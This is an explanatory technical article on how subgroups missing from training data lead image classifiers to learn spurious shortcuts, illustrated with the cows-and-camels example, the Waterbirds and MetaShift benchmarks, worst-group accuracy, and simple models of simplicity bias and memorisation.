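# How subgroups missing from training data make classifiers fail

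## What a missing subgroup does to a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort photographs into "cow" and "camel", chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or online comments into "toxic" and "harmless". The correct category of an example is its label. To build a modern classifier, developers collect a training set, which is a few thousand to many millions of examples whose labels they already know. A training algorithm, rather than a developer, then sets the classifier's rule by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the labels.

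A model could match its training set by memorising it, so developers hold back some examples for a test. Usually they shuffle the whole collection and split it in two. This produces an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same mixture of cases in roughly the same proportions. The similarity is often deliberate. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

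An ordinary test set comes from shuffling the collection and setting part of it aside, so if the collection has almost no examples of some kind, the test set has almost none either. A high score then gives very little information about how the classifier will do on such examples in use. The shortage can also make an irrelevant cue look like a dependable sign of the label.

### Cows, camels and grass

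The usual illustration is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues. In it, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on these fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to classify the training data by whether the landscape was green or beige.

Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. Each of these four sets is a subgroup, meaning a set of examples that share an attribute (here the background) and usually also a label. The shape of the animal is the core feature, which determines the correct label. The background is a spurious attribute, which means it is correlated with the label in these photographs but need not be elsewhere. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses similar proportions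 in a synthetic test problem based on the same example, where animal and background match in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the data source.

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. The other 50 are counterexamples, training examples that the rule gets wrong. Without them, the rule is right on every remaining photograph, and so is a rule based on the animal, so the training data can't distinguish the two. A test set with equal numbers of all four subgroups can, because the background rule gets half of it wrong.

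| Rule | All 1,000 photographs | All 50 counterexamples deleted | Only camels on grass deleted | Balanced test, average | Balanced test, worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow, sand means camel | 95% | 100% | 97.4% | 50% | 0% |
| Grass means cow; on sand, go by the animal | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Go by the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The background rule scores 0% on two subgroups of the balanced test, cows on sand and camels on grass. It would have scored 100% on an ordinary test set drawn from the same 950 photographs as the training set.

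### Why the rare cases cost so little

Standard training, known formally as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. In the notation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with the average written out over $n$ training examples, it picks

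$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $x_i$ for an input and $y_i$ for its label. Sorting the same sum by subgroup gives

$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \pi_g \, R_g(\theta),$$

in which $R_g$ is the average loss on subgroup $g$ and $\pi_g$ is that subgroup's share of the training data. Cows on sand have a share of 0.025. A model that gets every one of them wrong adds two and a half percentage points to its error rate, and that is the whole penalty. In the words of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), relying on background colour "barely hurts the loss". For a missing subgroup even this penalty disappears. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, point out that its share is zero, so its term drops out of the sum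 and the model's behaviour on it has no effect on the quantity that training minimises.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the loss in use as the same sum, but with each subgroup weighted by its share in use. The damage therefore depends on how much the shares change and how much the error rates differ between subgroups. The background rule has 0% error on two subgroups and 100% on the other two. When each failing subgroup's share rises from 2.5% to 25%, the rule's overall error rises from 5% to 50%. If a model had the same error rate on every subgroup, a change in the shares would not affect its overall error.

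If the animal were always plain to see, standard training on all 1,000 photographs would find the animal rule, which classifies 100% of them correctly, compared with 95% for the background rule. In real photographs, however, the animal may be small, blurred or half hidden, and then the background is useful even when counterexamples are present.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, study a model that makes this exact. Each image reduces to two noisy measurements, one of the core feature and one of the spurious attribute. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ express how cleanly each measurement separates its two values, and $\tau$ is the weight that a linear classifier puts on the spurious attribute relative to the core feature. When the two labels are equally common and neither is harder than the other, their formula for the accuracy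 on a subgroup reduces to

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1 + \tau^2 m_2)}}\right)\right),$$

with a plus sign where background and animal match and a minus sign where they do not. (The error function, erf, turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability.)

When $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, the moderate setting that Pan and colleagues use, a classifier that puts no weight on the background gets 92.1% on every subgroup. With the cow and camel proportions, however, the background weight that maximises training accuracy is about 0.55. This weight raises accuracy to 97% on the matching subgroups and lowers it to 71% on the mismatched ones, while the training average rises to 96%. Without the counterexamples, the best weight is 1. Accuracy on the matching subgroups then rises by less than another half a point, and accuracy on the mismatched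 ones falls to 50%, which is chance. The two measurements are equally easy to read in this calculation, so the reliance on the background comes from the proportions alone.

A training set does not need equal numbers from every subgroup. Pan and colleagues computed the theoretical accuracy on a balanced test for 117,649 mixtures of the four subgroups. The balanced mixture reached 0.921, but a tenth of the mixtures scored above 0.918, and some of these were far from balanced.

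### Deleting only one subgroup

If the 25 cows on sand are put back and only the camels on grass are left out, every animal on grass in the remaining 975 photographs is a cow. On sand, 25 of the 500 animals are cows, so a model has to use the animal itself to classify all of them correctly. The simplest rule that fits all the photographs is to label anything on grass a cow and examine the animal only on sand. A model that learns this rule would probably label camels on grass as cows but rarely label cows as camels.

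This failure is expected but not guaranteed, since the data don't rule out a network that learns to tell the two shapes apart on sand and does the same on grass. But there is some reason to think that standard training does not produce such a network reliably. Mahajan and colleagues construct a small example with four round clouds of points, centred at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and remove one cloud from training. If the horizontal coordinate represents the animal and the vertical one the background, the missing cloud is the camels on grass. Standard training on the other three clouds yields a boundary that cuts through the region of the missing one. At the centre of that region, the best possible rule for the three remaining clouds gives odds of about 1.14 to 1 for "cow", so it misclassifies slightly more than half of the camels there. That is well below the 100% error in the idealised version, but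 the rule is still useless for camels on grass.

The same paper reports deletions from real benchmarks. When the researchers removed one rare subgroup from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, accuracy on the worst subgroup fell from 62.3% to 38.3%, while the other three averaged about 91% (calculated from the 78% average across all four subgroups, weighted equally). The lopsided rule predicts this pattern if the worst subgroup is the deleted one.

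Their results on celebrity portraits are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes how a classifier for blond hair comes to rely on gender when its training data has every combination of hair colour and gender except blond women. With that subgroup removed, Mahajan and colleagues measured 87% accuracy on average and 4% on the worst subgroup, compared with 52% on the worst subgroup when nothing was removed. But the removal left blond men as the only examples of blond hair, and Sagawa and colleagues count just 1,387 of them among the 162,770 images in the full training set. The 4% therefore probably reflects both the missing combination and how rare blond hair of any kind had become.

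### Shortcuts, and a score that exposes them

The rule about grass is what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on an ordinary test set but fails on data that differ systematically from them. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

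Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass an ordinary test. The network learned location, and its performance dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Stars at the top left were a missing subgroup, like the camels on grass. They add that a convolutional network, which is built to respond to patterns wherever they occur in an image, could not have learned the location rule, so which rule a network learns from the same data depends on its design.

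A weakness of this definition is that whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". A classifier that will never be shown a camel on grass loses no accuracy by relying on the grass. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified formal definition, with some identifying shortcut features by the high accuracy they give on ordinary test data and others by how easily small adversarial changes to the input disrupt them.

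Measurement is on safer ground. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}_{\text{test}}} \Pr\left(f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{test}}$ is the collection of subgroups in the test data. For the rule about grass it is 0% on the balanced test, where the average is 50%. The small subscript matters a good deal. As *Mind the GAP* (2024) specifies, the minimum runs over the groups represented in the test data. If nobody photographed a camel on grass for the test either, the minimum runs over the remaining subgroups and the lopsided rule gets 100%. Someone has to suspect the gap, and collect examples to fill it in the test set, before this score can reveal anything.

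### Four ways for the proportions to differ

Researchers call the general situation subpopulation shift: the shares of the subgroups change between training and use, while, as *ProME* (2026) puts the simplest case, the examples within each subgroup can stay just as they were. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, break it down into four basic types. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as a product:

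$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and in use. Problems come from the middle factor, the evidence from the attributes, or from $P(y)$, the overall frequency of the label. In the table, $a'$ and $y'$ stand for another attribute value and another label.

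| Type | Condition in training | Condition at test time | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The attribute goes with the label in training and not at test time: grass with cows. |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | One attribute value is much commoner than another in training, and equally common at test time: daylight against night, for both animals. |
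| Class imbalance | $p(Y=y) \gg p(Y=y')$ | $p(Y=y) = p(Y=y')$ | One label is much commoner than another in training, and equally common at test time: 900 cows and 100 camels. |
| Attribute absent from training ("attribute generalization") | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for every unseen $a$ | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0$ for every $a$ | Some attribute value never occurs in training and does occur at test time: either animal in snow. |

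In the original 1,000 photographs, if we ignore the animal's shape, the middle factor for grass is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for cows and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for camels, so grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 19. Without the counterexamples, the factor for camels is zero, and no finite amount of evidence from the shape can outweigh it. The condition for a spurious correlation can hold only if the core features leave some doubt about the label. If the shape already makes it certain that the animal is a cow, the label adds no information about the background, and the two sides of the condition are equal.

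The missing camels on grass do not fit neatly into any one row. Training includes grass, but only with cows. Mahajan and colleagues reserve the name compositional shift for this case, in which every attribute value and every label occurs somewhere in training but some pairing of them does not. To identify their fourth type in real datasets, Yang and colleagues check only whether the test set contains any subgroup missing from training, which would count camels on grass as well as animals in snow. They also note that real datasets usually show several types together. The toy example does too, since deleting 25 camels on grass removes a combination, makes grass a perfect sign of "cow", and leaves 500 cows against 475 camels.

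## Birds on the wrong background

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already built a classifier with the same fault as the one in the cows and camels thought experiment. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The training data therefore lacked two subgroups, huskies in snow and wolves without snow. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two animals apart. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

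To test whether people would notice the flaw, the researchers showed participants ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it, a strong hint that the classifier was relying on snow. Even so, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once the researchers added explanations of individual predictions. The sample was small, as they acknowledge, and because they trained the model on 20 pictures chosen to mislead it, the experiment doesn't show how often such a rule arises by accident.

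In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained networks to recognise animals in ordinary photographs from camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot. The researchers tested the networks on new pictures from the same cameras and on pictures from cameras at new locations. The error rate more than doubled at the new locations, even when they cropped each picture to the animal. They also gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service, which identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach.

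A new camera location changes the light, distances, angles and mix of species as well as the background, so the camera-trap results can't show how much of the drop in performance the background causes by itself. Measuring that requires controlling which animal appears against which background.

### Cut-out birds on borrowed scenes

Sagawa and colleagues got that control in 2019 by making the pictures themselves. They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which labels each bird's species and marks its pixels. They classed seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water scene (an ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (a bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another collection, Places. In the training set, they put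 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, is probably the most widely used test of its kind.

The table gives the size of each subgroup in the dataset and in a later "100%" version, which has no counterexamples in training. The counts come from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

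| Subgroup | Training, 95% version | Training, 100% version | Validation, both | Test, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Unlike the cows and camels, the two kinds of bird are not equally common, which makes one background more misleading than the other. In the 95% version, 98.4% of the 3,554 training birds on land are landbirds, but only 85.2% of the 1,241 on water are waterbirds. A waterbird on land therefore has both the more misleading background and the rarer label. Yang and colleagues find a spurious correlation, an attribute imbalance and a class imbalance in Waterbirds, which are three of their four types of shift. A low score on the worst subgroup reflects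 all three.

Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a network trained the standard way correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land, 93.6% of waterbirds on water, 77.8% of landbirds on water and 57.3% of waterbirds on land.

The test set has a different balance from the training set because the rare subgroups would otherwise be too small to measure accuracy reliably. At the training proportions, about 64 of the test pictures would show a waterbird on land, and an accuracy of 60% on them would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues instead put half the landbirds and half the waterbirds on each background, which gives 642 pictures of waterbirds on land and reduces the standard error to about two points. They could do this only because they made the pictures themselves, whereas the sizes of the rare subgroups in the celebrity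 portraits were already fixed. The four test subgroups in Waterbirds still differ in size because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

Because of this design, "average accuracy" can mean several things. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four subgroup accuracies by each subgroup's share of the training set, to estimate accuracy on an ordinary test set. Applied to Kumar's four figures, this gives 97.0%. Kumar reports 85.8%, the plain average over the test pictures, and counting the four subgroups equally would give 82.1%. The network misclassifies 43% of waterbirds on land, but these errors lower the weighted average by only half a point.

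Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set too. Developers use a validation set to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and they usually split it off from the training data at random. A random split of this size would contain only 13 or 14 pictures of a waterbird on land, so each picture would change the accuracy on that subgroup by about seven percentage points. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 such pictures, which makes tuning much easier than usual, as Sagawa and colleagues point out.

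### Taking the counterexamples away

Liu and colleagues applied standard training to both versions. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% in the 95% version to 46.4% in the 100% version, a loss of 18.5 points from a change to about 5% of the training set. Average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 74.8%.

The table shows that the 100% version replaces the 240 counterexamples with pictures with matching backgrounds. It still has 4,795 training pictures, whereas deletion would have left 4,555. The replacements are not simply the same birds on matching backgrounds, because the 100% version has 12 fewer waterbirds and 12 more landbirds.

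The test pictures probably differ too, even though the counts are identical. Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without training it on either version. Its worst-group accuracy was 41.6% on the 95% version and 47.9% on the 100% version. The Waterbirds training pictures cannot have affected those scores, so the six-point gap suggests that the test pictures are different.

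Another experiment limits how much of the fall these differences can explain. Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds from both versions, then trained and tested on the birds alone. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% for the 95% version and 83.0% for the 100% version. If the birds themselves account for only about three points, most of the 18.5-point fall must come from the backgrounds. Two other results support this. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP on each version, its worst-group accuracy was 70.2% with counterexamples and 48.8% without. In the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, which actually dropped a subgroup, accuracy on the worst subgroup fell by 24 points.

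The averages also help identify which birds the network got wrong. Exactly half of the test pictures have a mismatched background. If the reported averages run over the test pictures, 90.7% means that the network got at least 81% of the mismatched half right, even if it made no mistakes on the other half. Waterbirds on land are only 22% of the mismatched pictures, so for the average to be that high, they must have been the subgroup at 64.9%, with landbirds on water at about 86% or better. In the 100% version, the same calculation gives only about 50% for the mismatched half, provided the network still got nearly all the matching pictures right. Accuracy on landbirds on water must therefore have fallen to roughly 50% as well. In the 95% version, 184 training examples had been enough to keep accuracy on that subgroup reasonably high.

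The network given standard training without counterexamples scored 46.4%, probably because it used both the bird and the background rather than guessing between the two possible answers. A network that used only the background would get 0% on the mismatched pictures, and one given only the bird got 83% on its worst subgroup. The score of 46.4% lies between these, so the network still made some use of the bird.

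Worst-group accuracy also seems to depend more on chance when the training data contains no counterexamples. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points in the 95% version and 6.9 in the 100% version. This may be because the training pictures no longer determine how much the network should rely on each cue, so accidents such as the order in which it sees them matter more. Two versions are too few to tell whether accuracy declines steadily as counterexamples become rarer or drops suddenly when the last ones are removed.

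### Why the published baselines disagree

Published results for standard training on Waterbirds vary. On the 95% version, Kumar reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, Liu and colleagues report 64.9%, and Yang and colleagues report 69.1%. Sagawa and colleagues report four figures, ranging from 6.7% to 63.7%.

| Source | How the researchers ran standard training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
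| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass over the training set | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | A very strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% |
| Kumar | Trained until the loss levelled off; one run | 57.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 passes, usual settings | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Best of a grid of settings, judged by the worst subgroup in validation | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Settings from a grid search; several runs | 64.9% |
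| Yang and colleagues | Best of 16 random settings, judged by the worst class in validation; three runs | 69.1% |

"Standard training" specifies what the algorithm minimises, but not how long training runs, how strongly the developers penalise large weights or how they choose among the resulting models. These choices all affect accuracy on rare subgroups far more than average accuracy. After one pass through the training data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the scores of a classifier that used only the background. After 300 passes, average accuracy had risen by 3.5 points to 97.3%, and worst-group accuracy had risen by more than 50 points.

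The scores in the table are mostly higher where researchers tried many settings to find a good model. Kumar's network and the 300-pass network both trained to completion without such a search, and their scores of 57.3% and 60.0% are close enough for chance to explain the difference. In this experiment, Yang and colleagues chose a model without using background labels, by comparing each model's validation accuracy on whichever class of bird it classified less accurately. Their choice still benefited from the balance that Sagawa and colleagues built into the validation set, because half of its waterbirds are on land and a model that ignores the bird therefore does badly on that criterion.

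The criterion for stopping training can matter a lot. Yang and colleagues compared such criteria on six other datasets. On average, stopping at the best overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available, while stopping at the best worst-class accuracy left it only 1.8 points below.

Some of the disagreement is noise. The three runs behind the 69.1% have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, which is larger than the gap between that figure and the 64.9% of Liu and colleagues, so I would not treat that difference as meaningful. The gap of almost 12 points between Kumar's result and that of Yang and colleagues is harder to attribute to chance, and the search over settings is the most likely reason for it. A repair method that reaches 75% could appear to gain 18 points or 6, depending on which paper's baseline is used. Comparisons within one paper, such as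 the fall from 64.9% to 46.4%, are much safer.

### Does the pasting exaggerate the problem?

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and it probably overstates how much backgrounds mislead classifiers. A pasted bird casts no shadow, has no reflection, and may be the wrong size for the scene. The backgrounds come from only four types of scene, which makes land and water unusually easy to tell apart, whereas a real gull on land is often on a beach with the sea in view. The researchers also chose the 95% figure themselves. The birds are hard to classify even without any background, with a worst-group accuracy of only 85.6%, so backgrounds don't explain the whole gap between 64.9% and 100%.

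MetaShift, which Liang and Zou released in 2022, sorts natural photographs by what else appears in them. Yang and colleagues used a version with cats and dogs, in which standard training reached 82.1% accuracy on the worst subgroup, 13 points higher than on Waterbirds. The difference could come from the absence of pasting, which would support the objection, but it could also come from the subgroup proportions, since the smallest subgroup makes up 8.6% of the training set in this version and only 1.2% in Waterbirds.

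SpuCo Dogs, another set of natural photographs, comes closer to matching the proportions. Its training set has 10,000 big dogs outdoors and 10,000 small dogs indoors, with 500 of each in the other setting, so the background matches the label about 95% of the time. The two labels are also equally common, which removes one of the complications in Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 54.5% with standard training, about ten points lower than their figure for Waterbirds. The size of a dog is hard to judge from a photograph, so the network may have relied more on the background.

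The most informative comparison uses MetaShift with whole subgroups missing. Liu and colleagues trained on 611 cats, all on sofas or beds, and on dogs that appeared with two other kinds of object. They then tested on 201 cats and 259 dogs photographed with shelves, which never occurred in training. Only the training dogs changed across the four versions of the experiment. The distance in the table, a measure taken from MetaShift, shows how far the dogs' training scenes are from dogs with shelves.

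| Training dogs appear with | Distance | Number of training dogs | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 558 | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 395 | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 512 | 73.6% | 61.9% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 777 | 69.2% | 52.6% |

When some of the training dogs were on beds, a bedroom was no longer a reliable sign of a cat, and the classifier did fairly well on animals beside shelves. When all the training dogs were with boats or surfboards, worst-group accuracy fell by 26 points. That version had the most dogs, so a shortage of them can't be the reason. The reported average and the spread between the subgroups imply an accuracy of about 53% for dogs and 91% for cats, which means the classifier called nearly half of the dogs beside shelves cats. It had never seen either animal with a shelf,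 but shelves are usually indoors, and every animal it had seen on household furniture was a cat.

So the failure does not depend on pasting birds onto new backgrounds. With no counterexamples, natural photographs produced a worst-group accuracy of 52.6%, not far from the 46.4% of the 100% version of Waterbirds. The photographs are less controlled, since a dog on a surfboard may differ from a dog in a living room in its pose, its distance from the camera and how wet it is. The selection is also still artificial, because researchers decided which dogs to leave out. A collection that nobody has arranged may seldom have such a complete gap.

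## Why training prefers the shortcut

Without counterexamples, a rule based on the background and a rule based on the animal both fit every training photograph, so training error doesn't distinguish between them. The training algorithm and the model's design determine which rule the model learns, because they make some rules easier to learn than others. Researchers call this an inductive bias.

Classifiers rely on backgrounds partly because some animals are blurred or half-hidden. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that classifiers also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label. They looked for the cause in tasks that should be easy, and a very small model is enough to illustrate most of their argument.

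### A classifier with two weights

This model is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Reduce each photograph of a cow or camel to two numbers, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The core feature $x_1$ equals $y$, so it has size 1. The spurious feature $x_2$ is $+B$ on grass and $-B$ on sand, where $B$ expresses how strongly the background registers compared with the animal. The classifier has one weight for each feature, and its score on an example is

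$$s = y\,(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2),$$

which is positive when the answer is right. Training picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1.

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most models, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent with the usual losses would, given unlimited time, turn the weights towards the direction of the shortest vector, which is why we choose that vector. The resulting classifier leaves the widest gap between the two classes, so researchers call it the max-margin classifier.

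If every cow is on grass and every camel on sand, all the training examples impose the same condition, $w_1 + B w_2 \ge 1$. The shortest solution is

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{(1, B)}{1+B^2},$$

and an example from a missing subgroup, such as a camel on grass, scores

$$w_1 - B w_2 = \frac{1-B^2}{1+B^2}.$$

| Size of the background feature, $B$ | Weight on the animal | Weight on the background | Score on a missing subgroup |
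|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.6 (right) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (undecided) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 (wrong) |

For $B = 2$, a classifier that used only the animal would need a weight of 1 to reach the required score. One that used only the background would need a weight of 0.5, because each unit of weight on the background adds twice as much to the score. Their squared lengths are 1 and 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the mixture in the table. Both features predict the label perfectly in training, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from $B$.

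### Simple features and complex ones

Nobody can measure $B$ directly from a photograph, and how easily a deep network uses a cue depends on more than the cue's size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured ease by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only one feature. A feature is simple if a single threshold can split the classes. It is more complex if the classes alternate along it in five bands, because the boundary then needs four pieces.

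Researchers trained networks on synthetic data with one simple feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly alone. To see which features a network used, they shuffled some of them between examples and remeasured performance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

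The researchers repeated the test with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. The 50,000 training images were therefore missing two subgroups, zeros with trucks and ones with cars. All four network designs they tried relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Changing the photograph left a network's outputs essentially the same, so it would classify a truck under a zero as a car, with no less confidence than usual.

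Networks can learn a shortcut even when a more accurate feature is available. In another experiment, the simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while complex seven-band features still predicted every label correctly. After a search over training settings, networks of six sizes reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data and fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, apparently because they had memorised many of the training examples for which the simple feature was uninformative, instead of learning a complex feature that would have classified them all.

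How easily a network learns a cue therefore doesn't depend only on how well the cue predicts the label. Shah and colleagues also cite Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with colours, shapes and textures, in which training made a network rely more on relevant features that could already be partly read from the untrained network.

The two-weight model does not fully capture this behaviour, because it always gives the core feature some weight and favours whichever feature is larger. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can rely almost entirely on the simple feature even when the complex one separates the classes by a much wider gap. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more generally and showed that networks of this kind have it.

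A zero and a one are much easier to tell apart than a car and a truck, though, which probably makes the image result more extreme than it would be with ordinary photographs. In the earlier Waterbirds comparisons, a network trained without counterexamples still made some use of the bird.

Simplicity bias can also harm a subgroup without any shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), this happens when one group is more complex for the model than another, even if the data are balanced.

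### How a network can fit a counterexample without learning from it

Adding one camel on grass back to the two-weight model's training data introduces the condition $w_1 - B w_2 \ge 1$, because that photograph's score must also reach 1. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is $(1, 0)$, whatever the value of $B$. A single counterexample therefore reduces the background's weight to zero, however many ordinary photographs the training data contains.

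Real networks do not behave like this. They still rely on the background in Waterbirds, even though it has 240 counterexamples. Nagarajan and colleagues call the discrepancy an apparent paradox, because this model's four kinds of point seem to cover everything that matters about the cows and camels.

The model leaves out the details unique to each photograph, such as a particular branch or a speck of dust on the lens. A large network can use such details to recognise one training photograph and give it the right label. Suppose that each of $m$ counterexamples has a private noise component of length $\sigma$, and that these components are mutually perpendicular. A weight along one of these directions then changes the score of only one photograph. The majority photographs may also have noise, but assume there are far too many to memorise one at a time.

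Let $s$ be the score of a new counterexample, whose private noise the classifier has never seen. Since the majority must still score 1, the two shared weights are $w_1 = (1+s)/2$ and $w_2 = (1-s)/(2B)$. Each training counterexample gets $s$ from these weights and needs another $1-s$ from its private noise. The squared length of the whole weight vector is

$$\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1-s}{2B}\right)^2 + \frac{m(1-s)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

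The last term is the cost of memorisation, and it grows with the number of counterexamples. Minimising the sum for $B = 2$ gives

$$s = 1 - \frac{8}{5 + 16m/\sigma^2}.$$

| Counterexamples in training, $m$ (with $\sigma^2 = 100$) | Score on those in training | Score on a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.60 (wrong) |
| 10 | 1 | −0.21 (wrong) |
| 18 | 1 | −0.02 (wrong) |
| 19 | 1 | +0.005 (right) |
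| 100 | 1 | +0.62 (right) |

With ten counterexamples, the classifier gets every training example right and every new camel on grass wrong. At 19, shifting weight from the background to the animal becomes easier than memorising the exceptions one by one, so the classifier switches to relying on the animal. The switch happens at $m = 3\sigma^2/16$ counterexamples, so it takes more of them when the private noise is greater. With $\sigma^2 = 1{,}000$, it takes 188.

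Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analysed a richer version of this trade-off. Their core feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses only that feature has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority. They show that the squared length of the weight vector grows in proportion to the number of memorised examples, so the shortest vector relies on the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. Under certain conditions, including a majority of at least 2,000 out of every 2,001 examples, the resulting classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst subgroup wrong. The proof requires a majority that large, but classifiers can also fail on real datasets that are less imbalanced.

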